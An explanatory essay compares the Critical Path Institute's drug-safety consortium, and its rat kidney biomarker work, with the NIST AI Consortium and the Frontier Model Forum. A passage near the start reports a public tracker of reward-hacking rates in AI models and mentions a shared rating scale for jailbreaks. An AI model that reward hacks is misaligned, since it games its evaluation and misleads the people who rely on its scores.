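# The NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium and the Frontier Model Forum compared with the Critical Path Institute

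## The three bodies and the problem they share

The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), the NIST AI Consortium (the NIST consortium) and the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) are American organisations that get competing companies to work together on safety. C-Path does this for drug companies. The Forum is an association that AI developers run, and the NIST consortium is a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency.

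The three bodies face much the same problem. A company that wants to know whether its product is dangerous has to test it, but new products often have no settled test, so each company builds its own. These tests vary in quality, and outsiders have little basis for telling the good from the bad. The company's rivals are best placed to judge, because they know the field and have probably met the same failures, but the company has reasons not to show them its tests. A test costs money to develop, sharing it reveals something about how the company works, and the results may be embarrassing. Every company might gain if they all shared their tests and results, but it can still make no sense for any one of them to share first.

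In AI, Gray Swan (2026), a company that attacks AI models to find their weak points, opened a public tracker of safety results in December 2026 and complained that the leading laboratories test a great deal internally but keep much of the data private. Gray Swan sells testing and made the claim in a press release, which is reason for some caution. However, its own business is consistent with the claim, since it runs private evaluations for AI laboratories and pays for the public ones itself. The tracker covers, among other things, reward hacking, where a model earns a good score without doing the task. Gray Swan found the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, in five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These figures let outsiders compare models, but they don't show whether the tests inside Anthropic or OpenAI would have caught the same behaviour. In C-Path's Predictive Safety Testing Consortium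 (PSTC), drug companies find out from one another how good their own methods are.

AI companies also lack a common scale for rating what they find. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, many companies and evaluators have their own rating systems, and in November 2026 the Forum proposed a shared one for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

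### Founders, legal form and purpose

C-Path is the oldest of the three. It began in 2005 in response to the 2004 Critical Path report from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sauer (2016), in *Understanding the Role of Public-Private Partnerships to De-risk the Development Process*, described it as an independent 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities and for scientific and educational nonprofits. C-Path and the FDA agreed on a memorandum of understanding in 2005. Its stated purpose is to foster new tools for evaluating medical products. Sauer, who directed the PSTC at the time, stressed that the companies build and check the tools that drug development needs, and do not develop drugs together.

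Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. Their launch text, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, said that advanced AI needed further work on safety standards and evaluations, and offered the Forum as one way to do that work. The Forum is also a nonprofit, but a 501(c)(6), the class of business leagues and chambers of commerce. These organizations serve the common interests of a trade, and US law lets them lobby for those interests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* states that the Forum does not lobby. Its three stated tasks are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It focuses mainly on large risks to the public, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. For membership purposes,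 it defines a "frontier" model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months.

The NIST consortium is a research partnership run by a government agency, and organisations join by signing a contract with that agency. In its call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST invited companies, universities, nonprofits and other government bodies to help build a "new measurement science" for AI. Each organisation that NIST selects signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that a federal technology transfer statute (15 U.S.C. 3710a) allows US federal laboratories to use for research with outside organisations. If the law bars an organisation from signing a CRADA, NIST may let it join under a separate agreement. NIST also uses CRADAs outside the consortium. For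 example, it reports that its unit for testing AI models has signed one with the nonprofit OpenMined.

The two AI bodies share members. MeriTalk (2026) lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as members of the NIST consortium, and Anthropic is on NIST's published member list. All four founders of the Forum have therefore also joined the government's body. They apparently do not consider either body a substitute for the other, or at least see no harm in belonging to both.

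### From the Forum's launch to the renaming of the consortium

The AI side of the story is short, and most of its confusion comes from changes of name.

- 26 July 2023: the four companies launch the Forum. Axios, in *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers* (2023), covered it the same day.
- 2 November 2023: NIST publishes its call for members in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Organisations had until 15 January 2024 to send a letter of interest, according to NIST.
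- 8 February 2024: the government announces the consortium at a press briefing, where the director of NIST, Laurie Locascio, gave its reason as the need to measure what AI can do, where its limits lie and what effects it has (NIST (2024) printed her remarks). Its name was then the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium, or AISIC.
- 3 June 2025: the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announces that the US AI Safety Institute, a separate unit at NIST, will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The date comes from Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.
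- 29 May 2026: NIST renames the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, changes its purpose and calls for new members.

### What the change of purpose dropped and added

NIST's 2026 statement of purpose is an edited version of its 2023 one. In 2023, NIST wanted measurement methods that would promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", particularly for the most advanced systems. In its May 2026 notice, NIST (2026) kept the phrase "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics" but said these should promote "the development and use of AI". It removed the words "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy", as well as the special attention to the most capable models.

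The legal basis changed along with the wording. The 2023 call supported President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, issued three days earlier. President Trump revoked Biden's AI directives in his first week back in office, in January 2025, so the consortium lost much of its original mandate well before its name changed. The new notice is based on a 2020 act of Congress, Trump's order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and the July 2025 AI Action Plan.

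In its announcement, NIST also added innovation and adoption to the consortium's aims, alongside measurement, and tasked it with investing in AI-enabled science and promoting the use of American AI technology. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* adds investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption".

The change is easiest to see in the lists of expertise that NIST asks members to bring. The 2023 list had seventeen fields. By October 2026, NIST had removed seven of them from the list on its application page: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws), the study of how people and AI work together, and methods that treat technology and society as one system. It had added one, security vulnerabilities. Red-teaming groups can presumably still apply under that field or under testing, but a group that works on fairness would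 have a harder time finding a field that fits.

Much of this change happened before the May 2026 notice made it official. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a repost of a March 2025 WIRED article, describes new instructions to NIST's partners that removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". By March 2026 NIST was using the new name and the shorter statement of purpose on the consortium's web page.

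How much the change affected the actual work is harder to judge. NIST maintains that much of the earlier work will continue, and it is restarting a group on chemical and biological security from the consortium's first period. It also told members in July 2026 that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that they had slowed down or stopped. A body that promotes an industry may still be able to test its products honestly. C-Path also has a promotional aim. Sauer presented its consortia as a way to take risk out of drug development for the companies, and safety tests were one of the means. But C-Path's PSTC kept safety as the stated object of its work, while the NIST consortium dropped it from its statement of purpose.

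The wording changed again in the autumn of 2026, when President Trump signed an order under which federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Yadav, *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST therefore now invites applicants to help build a measurement science for super intelligence, though the consortium is still called the NIST AI Consortium. The order does not require changes to existing contracts (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*), so it should not by itself change the members' CRADAs.

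### CAISI is not the consortium

The consortium is easy to mistake for CAISI, partly because of NIST. NIST announced the consortium in February 2024 and placed it under the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and the two had nearly the same name. Both were later renamed without the word "safety", about a year apart.

CAISI is a government unit that tests AI models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading evaluations of American and foreign systems for capabilities that may threaten national security. In April 2026, for instance, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese company. The consortium, by contrast, is a group of outside organisations that work with NIST on how to measure AI in general. Members may describe it in public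 only in wording set by NIST, which includes the statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

When a developer lets CAISI test a model, a government office learns about that model, but the developer's rivals may learn nothing, and the developer's own tests may still be unverified. In a comparison with C-Path, CAISI's evaluations are therefore not evidence that the consortium has got companies to share their methods.

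CAISI has since changed its name again. NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists nearly the same tasks, word for word, as in 2025. The unit may also be moving closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House. The report relied on an unnamed White House official, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department could be reached for comment.

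### What C-Path's design consists of

The comparison uses two terms from the drug world. The first, a neutral broker, is a convener that does not compete with its members, is not controlled by them and does not regulate them. C-Path claims this role. Sauer called it a "trusted, neutral third party" that brings industry, academia and government together, while the FDA and its counterparts abroad do the regulating. The Forum does not currently fit the definition, because representatives of its member companies make up the board that oversees it. NIST comes closer, since it sells no AI models and the companies do not govern it. But it belongs to a government, and the events of 2025 and 2026 showed that a government can change its convener's purpose.

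Work is precompetitive when rivals can share it because none of them expects to win customers by keeping it private. Sauer's example is a database on Alzheimer's disease. Nine members of another C-Path consortium, the Coalition Against Major Diseases, contributed records of 6,500 patients from 24 clinical trials. All the patients were in the placebo arm and had not received the drug being tested. Such records show how the disease progresses, which every company in the field needs to know, and reveal little about any company's drug. The boundary of precompetitive work is not fixed. Sauer also included data from failed trials in what companies can share, even data on patients who received the drug.

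C-Path's design combines four features, and an AI body could have some of them without the others. Its management is neutral, so no member runs a project that examines its own methods and those of its rivals. Members pool data, which gives them more cases for checking a method than any one company has. They agree beforehand on what is precompetitive and keep their products out of the collaboration. Finally, regulators officially accept the results, which members cannot do themselves. In 2013 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency each endorsed a C-Path tool for simulating Alzheimer's trials, and a company that uses such a tool for its endorsed purpose does not have to justify it to regulators from scratch.

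## How C-Path gets rival drug companies to test each other's methods

The PSTC's first project was a set of urine tests that show whether a drug is damaging a rat's kidneys. Regulators in the United States and Europe accepted the tests in 2008, about two years after the FDA and C-Path announced the consortium. Both sets of regulators published their reasons, so the case is unusually easy to follow, including where the companies did not check each other's work.

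### Why the FDA could make little use of a company's own test

Drug developers test a new drug for harm in animals before giving it to people. By 2006, drug companies had developed their own tests for catching such harm early. According to the FDA's press release *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Drug Discovery Online, 2006), these tests were of "limited value to the FDA" because no independent party had validated them.

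Suppose a company reports that its drug doesn't harm the kidneys, based on a marker it developed that stayed low in every rat. The kidneys may have been healthy, or the marker may miss the kind of injury this drug causes. The company would prefer the first explanation, and if nobody else has tested the marker on known kidney poisons, the FDA must rely mostly on the company's word.

The kidney was a good place to start, because the accepted tests for kidney damage were poor. Toxicologists usually measured two waste products in the blood, creatinine and urea (measured as blood urea nitrogen, or BUN). Healthy kidneys remove both, so the levels rise when the kidneys fail. But kidneys have a lot of spare capacity, and a drug can injure much of the tissue before either level rises. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009), a review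 of the PSTC's data for the FDA, called both measures poor predictors of kidney damage from drugs.

Creatinine, BUN and the new urine tests are all biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body. Their advantage is that researchers can read them in a living animal. To see the damage directly, a pathologist has to examine slices of the dead animal's kidney under a microscope. This method, histopathology, is the gold standard, and the PSTC judged every biomarker by how well it agreed with what the pathologists saw.

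### From 22 candidates to seven

Under the 2006 plan, the companies would share the details of their methods and test one another's to see whether the results held up. C-Path's outside experts would help validate the methods. C-Path would collect the results and pass them to the FDA, which would base guidelines on the methods it found reliable. The consortium's first members were Bristol-Myers Squibb, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche, Schering-Plough and SRI International, a research institute that had helped found C-Path. The FDA advised the consortium without joining it. By 2010 the consortium included seventeen drug companies, according to a press release from the journal Nature Biotechnology.

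Two of these companies, Merck and Novartis, did most of the work on the kidney markers. According to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*, their researchers identified and tested the markers, then shared their findings with the other members for further study. The PSTC considered 22 candidates and put forward seven, since it had too little data on many of the others. The seven were kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), clusterin, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin, trefoil factor-3, albumin and total protein.

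KIM-1 is one such marker. A healthy adult rat's kidney produces very little of this protein. Injury to the tubules, the fine tubes that process the fluid filtered from the blood, makes their cells produce much more of it, and a piece of the protein breaks off and ends up in the urine. Scientists had known about KIM-1 since 1998, and the PSTC then gathered enough evidence for regulators to accept it.

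That evidence came from Merck, Novartis and an FDA laboratory. The table combines figures from Blank and colleagues with those in the European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009).

| | Novartis | Merck | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 19 | 20 | 4 |
| Compounds that harm the kidney | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Compounds that do not | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Rats per group | 6 | 4–6 | 3–6 |
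| New markers measured | KIM-1, clusterin, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin, total protein | KIM-1, albumin, trefoil factor-3 | KIM-1 |

The studies lasted up to about three weeks. Novartis contributed results from 739 rats. Merck measured albumin in 700 rats but KIM-1 in only 178. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston measured KIM-1 for Merck, and a company called Rules-Based Medicine measured it for Novartis, with antibodies from a Harvard laboratory.

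### Advice along the way, and what the regulators had to decide

The PSTC sent its first package on 15 June 2007. In July it met the American, European and Japanese regulators, who brought questions and a list of gaps in the evidence. By the end of November it had sent eight more submissions, mostly to answer such questions. The reviewers wanted to know, for instance, whether blood pigments or heavy metals in the urine would distort the readings. They also asked for the results for each animal, which the first package had left out.

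With those results, the FDA team could redo the companies' analyses, which a summary from C-Path would not have allowed. The team found discrepancies with Merck's version, discussed them with Merck in October, and received a revised analysis in November.

The regulators had to decide on qualification, a formal finding that any company may rely on a method for a stated purpose without proving it again. The stated purpose and its conditions are called the context of use. For KIM-1, this was detecting sudden drug damage to rats' kidney tubules in formal safety studies, alongside the older tests. A company that wants to use KIM-1 in dogs has to bring new evidence.

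A biomarker can also gain acceptance without a formal decision, when enough scientists publish on it and agree that it works. Blank and colleagues considered this route slow and unreliable. They set five criteria for the formal route. The marker must have the potential to improve drug development. It must provide better or different information than existing tests, and its developers must compare it with those tests against an accepted standard such as histopathology. The laboratory method must be sound. For use in people, the developers must also define which values are normal.

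This process didn't require a consortium, since the FDA would accept proposals from companies, universities or individual scientists. Merck could presumably have applied on its own for albumin and trefoil factor-3, which it alone had measured. But the PSTC offered a larger body of evidence and a single discussion with several regulators.

The FDA had an awkward double role, because its scientists supplied data for a package that their colleagues then judged. It has since adopted rules for such cases. *The Role of Public–Private Partnerships in Catalyzing the Critical Path* (Maxfield, Buckman-Garner and Parekh, 2017), written by three FDA employees, describes a formal process for staff who take part in consortia, meant to prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence. Staff may not discuss companies' confidential information with the other participants.

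### How the new markers compared with the old blood tests

A biomarker test needs a cut-off, the level at which a reading counts as a sign of injury. A lower cut-off catches more of the injured animals (higher sensitivity) but raises more false alarms in healthy ones (lower specificity). To compare markers without choosing a cut-off, the PSTC plotted the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. The area under this curve, called a receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the marker's performance. A perfect marker has an area of 1, and a marker no better than a coin flip has an area of 0.5. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen injured animal has a higher reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one.

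In the Novartis studies, KIM-1 scored 0.89 for damage to the tubules and clusterin 0.85, compared with 0.75 for BUN and 0.72 for creatinine. These figures come from 135 injured rats and about 600 uninjured ones. The gap was wider for damage to the glomeruli, the kidney's filters, where cystatin C scored 0.90, β2-microglobulin 0.89 and total protein 0.86, compared with 0.74 for BUN and 0.55 for creatinine. Creatinine was hardly better than chance at detecting this damage, though only 41 rats had it. At Merck, KIM-1 and albumin beat both BUN and creatinine. Trefoil factor-3 did not, but it added information to them.

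Merck, Novartis and the FDA also found nearly the same cut-off for KIM-1. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the reading had to rise 1.87-fold at Novartis, 1.88-fold at Merck and 1.77-fold at the FDA, although Novartis used a different strain of rat. This is probably the best evidence in the package that a result from one laboratory holds in another.

The reviewers suspected that the new markers' lead came from the most badly damaged kidneys, which almost any test would catch. They asked Merck and Novartis to repeat the analysis with only the milder grades of damage, and both companies reported that the new markers still performed better.

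The FDA overruled the PSTC on another point, which was whether to include rats that had received a kidney poison but whose kidneys looked normal under the microscope. Some of these rats had high readings. The PSTC wanted to leave the whole group out, arguing that the marker might have picked up an injury before it became visible, or that the pathologist, who looked at a single slice of one kidney, might have missed a small lesion. Both are possible, but leaving these rats out means a marker gets no penalty for what may be false alarms. The FDA team kept them in and counted their high readings as errors. The areas from Novartis given above use this stricter method.

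The evidence for KIM-1 still had weaknesses. Merck hadn't measured it in any of its nine studies of compounds that spare the kidney, so the evidence on false alarms came from just two compounds at Novartis. Some rats given high doses of those compounds had readings above the cut-off anyway. In the FDA's own experiments, rats given the highest dose of mercury had the worst possible kidney damage score, yet their KIM-1 rose less than their creatinine did. The reviewers suggested several explanations, including that dying cells stop making the protein or that mercury changes its shape so that the test no longer detects it. Each group had only three rats, but a marker that can fade when the damage is worst is unsafe to use alone.

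### How far the companies really checked each other

The original idea was that companies would repeat one another's tests, but in the package that went to the regulators, only one of the seven markers, KIM-1, had results from more than one laboratory. The results for albumin and trefoil factor-3 came from Merck alone, and those for the other four from Novartis alone. Only two of the kidney poisons, the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin, were used at all three sites. Even for KIM-1, Merck and Novartis never split a urine sample and compared their readings, so nobody could separate differences between the laboratories from differences between the rats.

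The gold standard was also open to bias, because the pathologists at Merck and Novartis knew which rats had received high doses when they scored the kidneys. This is normal in drug safety studies, where it helps pathologists notice subtle effects. But someone who expects damage is more likely to see it, which can make a biomarker look better than it is when it's being tested.

The FDA team proposed that Merck and Novartis exchange slides and score each other's. Instead, the PSTC arranged for a single pathologist at SRI International to score 115 slides from Merck and 141 from Novartis. He worked for neither company, though SRI was a founder of C-Path and a participant in the PSTC. Novartis didn't shuffle or relabel its slides as the FDA had asked, and Merck did so only in part, so he could have guessed which animals had received the drug. He also used a different grading scale from the one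 the PSTC had agreed on.

His results differed a good deal from the companies'. Novartis reported that he disagreed with its pathologists on whether an animal was injured at all in 42% of cases, mostly because he found damage where they had not. Of 57 rats whose kidneys Novartis had graded as normal, he found at least slight damage in 53. On his scores, the area for KIM-1 in the Novartis studies fell from 0.95 to 0.82 and that for clusterin from 0.93 to 0.84. (These figures leave out the disputed animals and cover only cisplatin and gentamicin.) Both markers still beat the old blood tests, which scored about 0.6 or lower. In the Merck studies, KIM-1 kept its lead, but albumin's lead disappeared.

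An outside reader changed the result for one of the two markers that the reviewers could check at Merck, and shrank the advantage of two more at Novartis. It's hard to know how much of this was due to bias, because the different scale and the quality of the slides may also have contributed. A proper exchange between the two companies would have resolved some of this uncertainty. The reviewers concluded that pathologists in future studies should not be told the treatment or the biomarker results.

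C-Path's management was also less separate from the companies than its role as a neutral broker suggests. The kidney working group's two co-chairs came from Novartis and Merck, the two companies whose data the project examined, and the Merck co-chair was also co-director of the PSTC. C-Path cared about the outcome too. While the FDA was still reviewing the data, C-Path's chief executive, Raymond Woosley, told the trade newsletter Pink Sheet that the markers were "far more sensitive" than the existing ones (*Biomarker qualification*). The FDA found only that some of them did better, on a limited number of compounds.

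In the kidney project, the most thorough check on the companies came from the regulators, who had the results for each animal and no stake in the markers. The consortium still mattered because it gave them the data in one package and answered their questions over several months. But describing the project as rivals testing each other's methods would be a stretch.

### What the regulators allowed

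The FDA's *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008), a letter dated 14 April, allowed companies to use the seven markers voluntarily in rat studies that support an application to start human trials. KIM-1, albumin, clusterin and trefoil factor-3 could indicate damage to the tubules. Total protein, β2-microglobulin and cystatin C could indicate damage to the glomeruli or a failure of the tubules to reabsorb proteins.

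Companies still had to measure creatinine and BUN and examine the kidneys under the microscope. The FDA did not qualify the markers for routine monitoring of people. A company that wanted to use them in a human trial had to agree on this with the FDA case by case. The European Medicines Agency reached much the same conclusion in April 2008 and, after a public consultation, published the final version of its conclusions in January 2009. Japan's regulator followed in 2010.

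This permission was modest, and later accounts tended to overstate it. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* (Mahajan and Gupta, 2010) said the tests would get drugs to market faster. Neither agency had any evidence that they would. A voluntary extra test in rats doesn't remove a step from drug development, though it may warn a company earlier that a drug is harmful.

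The narrow context of use explains how the agencies could accept such patchy data. If a marker gives a wrong result for a rat, the older tests and the microscope can still catch the mistake. The FDA called qualification an incremental process and invited the PSTC to submit more evidence for wider uses. In May 2010, PSTC members published much of their evidence in a special issue of *Nature Biotechnology*, with ten papers on the seven markers, as C-Path announced in *Critical Path Institute’s Predictive Safety Testing Consortium Announces Special Issue*.

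### Ten more years to reach human trials

The companies wanted to move on to human trials at once. After the 2008 decision on rats, they were already halfway through writing a clinical trial plan, according to Pink Sheet's *Nephrotoxicity Biomarker Prepares For Clinic After FDA Blesses Animal Test*. But the FDA did not qualify a set of kidney markers for human trials until 25 July 2018, according to its *List of Qualified Biomarkers*. That was more than ten years after the decision on rats and twelve years after the PSTC began.

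The human set has six markers. Three come from the original seven (clusterin, cystatin C and KIM-1), and the other three are new. The PSTC developed the set with the Biomarkers Consortium of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that supports the US government's medical research agency. C-Path (2018) called the set the first safety biomarker that the FDA had qualified for clinical use.

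The context of use is again narrow. Researchers may use the set in Phase 1 trials, the first and smallest stage of testing in people, if the participants are healthy volunteers and there is already reason to suspect that the drug harms the tubules. They combine the six readings into a composite measure. Under the FDA's conditions, this measure supplements the standard ones and does not replace them.

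Part of the delay probably comes from the difficulty of testing the markers in people. Researchers can kill a rat and look at its kidneys, but they can't do that to a healthy volunteer, so they lose the gold standard that made the first project possible. They also need to know what readings are normal in people, so the PSTC and its partner measured the markers in healthy volunteers. Blank and Thompson (2016) reviewed this study and others for the FDA in *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission*. Both reviewers had also been on the team that judged the rat data. Their review is dated December 2016, and the FDA took another year and a half to reach a formal decision.

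The kidney work continues. Bioanalysis Zone's *FDA endorses urine biomarker panel for monitoring drug-related kidney injury risks* describes another set of urine markers that received the FDA's support, although the team had not yet submitted the full evidence for qualification.

### How much C-Path has got qualified, and how quickly

The rat markers were qualified quickly compared with other tools. Maxfield and colleagues list the main tools that consortia had taken to regulators by the middle of 2016. The next table shows the tools from C-Path's consortia that a regulator had qualified, and adds the human kidney markers of 2018. The last column counts the years from the start of the consortium to the first qualification, which is a rough measure because much of the research began earlier.

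| Tool | Consortium and starting year | Qualified by | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kidney markers for rats | PSTC, 2006 | FDA and Europe 2008, Japan 2010 | 2 |
| Size of the hippocampus, a brain region, for choosing patients in Alzheimer's trials | Coalition Against Major Diseases, 2008 | Europe 2011 | 3 |
| Computer model for planning Alzheimer's trials | Coalition Against Major Diseases, 2008 | FDA and Europe 2013 | 5 |
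| Laboratory model for testing tuberculosis drugs | Critical Path to TB Drug Regimens, 2010 | Europe 2015 | 5 |
| Kidney volume as a predictor of polycystic kidney disease | Polycystic Kidney Disease Outcomes Consortium, 2010 | Europe 2015, FDA 2016 | 5 |
| Six kidney markers for healthy volunteers | PSTC, 2006 | FDA 2018 | 12 |

Six tools in thirteen years is not many, though the list may be incomplete, since Maxfield and colleagues offered it as examples. Only two of the six test whether a drug is safe, and both concern the kidney. In 2017 the PSTC was still in talks with regulators about markers for injury to the liver, muscles, heart, blood vessels, testicles and pancreas. For some of these it had received a letter of support, in which a regulator calls a marker promising and encourages more research. Such a letter helps to attract attention, but companies can't rely on the marker as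 they could if it were qualified.

The first project had advantages that later ones lacked. Merck and Novartis already had many of the results, often from studies they had designed for other purposes. The FDA was also running a pilot and accepted evidence with faults that it asked future applicants to avoid. Blank and colleagues wanted new studies designed for the purpose, with more compounds, more slices of each kidney and pathologists who don't know the treatment. Such studies produce better evidence but take more time and money, so the two-year figure is a poor guide to how long a new consortium would need.

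### Whether companies use the tests

Qualifying a test is only worthwhile if companies then use it, and there is little evidence that they do. Goldman, Compton and Mittleman (2013), in *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines*, wrote that companies had told the FDA of "extensive use" of the rat markers. Companies had used them to test new drug candidates and to re-examine promising ones they had abandoned, which means that a better safety test can rescue a drug as well as stop one. But the article gives no figures, and Compton headed C-Path at the time.

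Another group, the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute, ran its own project on kidney markers, and regulators qualified the results in 2010. An article on its work, *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, claims that those markers have become routine across the industry, but this too is a consortium's account of its own success. Pfizer provides a more concrete case for the human markers, having measured them in people who took two of its drug candidates, both of which had injured the kidneys of rats.

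As late as 2020, *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury* expressed hope that trials beyond Phase 1 would use the human markers. It also recommended markers of this kind for animal studies, twelve years after regulators had first allowed them. People don't usually recommend what everybody already does, so the markers may have been less routine than their promoters claim. A count of how many rat studies submitted to the FDA include them would show how routine they are.

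### Whether companies are willing to share

Competitors have an obvious reason to hold back, and the kidney project does little to show that they didn't, because they didn't have to reveal much that they would have wanted to hide. Most of the compounds that the companies named were well-known drugs or poisons, such as cisplatin, gentamicin and mercury, and a rival could learn almost nothing about a company's plans from results on these. Merck identified one of its compounds only by the code name "carbapenem A". When the FDA suggested that the companies read each other's slides, the PSTC chose a different method. This doesn't prove bad faith, and the companies had a practical reason to keep their data apart because they used different rat strains.

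C-Path's defenders can fairly answer that a precompetitive consortium should stick to well-known poisons, because precompetitive work leaves out whatever gives a company an edge. Merck and Novartis also did share the results of individual animals, including those that made their markers look worse. Goldman and colleagues firmly support such partnerships but still counted managing intellectual property among their significant challenges.

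C-Path's latest project will be a harder test of the willingness to share. *Critical Path Institute Launches New Approach Methodologies Developer Coalition* (2026) describes a coalition for alternatives to animal testing, which C-Path launched on 19 May 2026. These alternatives include chips of living human cells that imitate an organ, other laboratory-grown tissues, and computer models. They can reveal harm that animal studies miss, but each developer has so far had to work out for itself how to get its method qualified. The coalition wants to write a common framework for qualifying the laboratory models, so that a drug company can tell which model suits which purpose, such as detecting liver damage.

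The founding members include CN Bio, Emulate, InSphero and four other companies, as well as a patient foundation. Members such as Emulate develop the testing methods themselves, so if the coalition compares them, customers may learn whose method is worse. Drug companies in the PSTC, such as Merck and Novartis, did not have this problem, because they sell drugs and could share a better kidney test without hurting their business. Common standards of evidence are easier for the coalition to agree on, since every developer gains if regulators accept such methods at all, and C-Path has sensibly started there. It also intends the coalition to speak for the developers with "a unified voice" before regulators. That helps the members, but it is advocacy, and C-Path will have to combine it with its role as a neutral broker when its own members' methods are judged.

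## Who joins, who pays and who decides

Rival companies will only share their results with a convener they trust, and C-Path says it can be trusted because it is neutral. A convener can be neutral in one respect but not in another. If it competes with its members, it has a reason to favour its own products. If it depends on their fees, it has a reason not to annoy them, even if it sells nothing. A convener with no products and no company funding may still have little authority, because its members or a regulator can overrule it. C-Path, the NIST consortium and the Forum differ on all of these points.

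### How C-Path came to accept money from drug companies

At first, C-Path refused money from the companies it worked with, so that all of them could trust it as a third party. *Critical Path Institute and the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Walker, 2011) describes the rule, which barred funding from organisations that develop FDA-regulated products and from anyone whose money would create a real or perceived conflict of interest.

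C-Path could afford this rule because it had other funders. The University of Arizona, the city of Tucson and local philanthropies pledged more than $9 million over five years, and Science Foundation Arizona, which had state and private money, gave more than $14 million. The FDA added about $2 million a year. But in the summer of 2012, the Arizona Daily Star, a Tucson newspaper, reported that the local money was about to run out.

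C-Path's board gave up the rule in February 2012. According to C-Path's *2012 Annual Report* (2012), the board allowed C-Path to spend consortium members' fees on its own staff, after asking the FDA and the companies whether this would damage its reputation as a neutral party. The companies were not impartial judges of whether their own money was a problem, although each also had reason to worry that its rivals' money might buy influence.

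The Arizona Daily Star described the change as permission to collect fees from companies at all, while Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Institute's New Business Model* (2012) described it as permission to use such fees for overhead. Companies may already have been paying some of the costs of individual projects, though that would be hard to reconcile with the rule as Walker stated it. Either way, the companies in the consortia were now paying part of the salaries of the people who managed them.

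By 2013 about a third of C-Path's budget of roughly $7.5 million came from company fees, a third from the FDA and a third from foundations, its chief executive, Martha Brumfield, told the Arizona Daily Star. She said that some people at C-Path had been reluctant to charge fees because of possible conflicts of interest, but that C-Path had earned enough trust to stay impartial. Brumfield had spent twenty years at Pfizer, one of the PSTC's first members, before joining C-Path. An outsider would want stronger evidence of impartiality than her assurance, though her time at Pfizer doesn't show that she was wrong.

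### Where C-Path's money comes from now

C-Path's income has since grown to about $48 million a year, more than six times its 2013 budget. The table uses C-Path's own slides from October 2024, its *Frequently Asked Questions* and its *FDA Acknowledgement* (2025).

| Period | FDA and its parent department | Other sources | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fiscal year 2024 (from the slides) | $19.4 million | $16.4 million | 54% |
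| Fiscal year 2024 | $23.7 million | $18.9 million | 56% |
| Fiscal year 2025 | $20.7 million | $27.3 million | 43% |

The government's share fell by thirteen percentage points in the last year, mostly because other income rose by $8.5 million. The government's contribution also fell by $3.0 million. C-Path still gave the 56% figure in a July 2026 press release. That figure is the older one, because the total behind it matches the $42.6 million in revenue that Impala's *Critical Path Institute*, a profile in a nonprofit database, gives for the 2024 filing year.

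The FDA seems to be continuing its funding of C-Path, which it provides through a long-running cooperative agreement, a kind of grant under which the agency takes part in the work. HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, lists the agreement at $97.8 million for the ten years to August 2024. NIH RePORTER's *Critical Path Public Private Partnerships*, an entry in the US government's register of research grants, shows a further award of $13.4 million in fiscal year 2024 and a project period that now runs to August 2029.

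C-Path's dependence on drug companies is harder to measure. Its funding statements group them with foundations, such as the Gates Foundation and the Michael J. Fox Foundation, so the 57% of funding that came from other sources in 2025 is only an upper limit on the companies' share. C-Path offers itself to companies and regulators as a neutral party, and publishing the companies' share would be an easy way to support that claim.

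### Who can overrule C-Path

C-Path has few means of competing with the companies in its consortia. It has no laboratories, drug chemists or patent lawyers, as the Arizona Daily Star reported in 2018, when more than 60 drug and diagnostics companies took part. It also stays out of disputes over particular drugs and does not discuss any product under development or review with companies or regulators.

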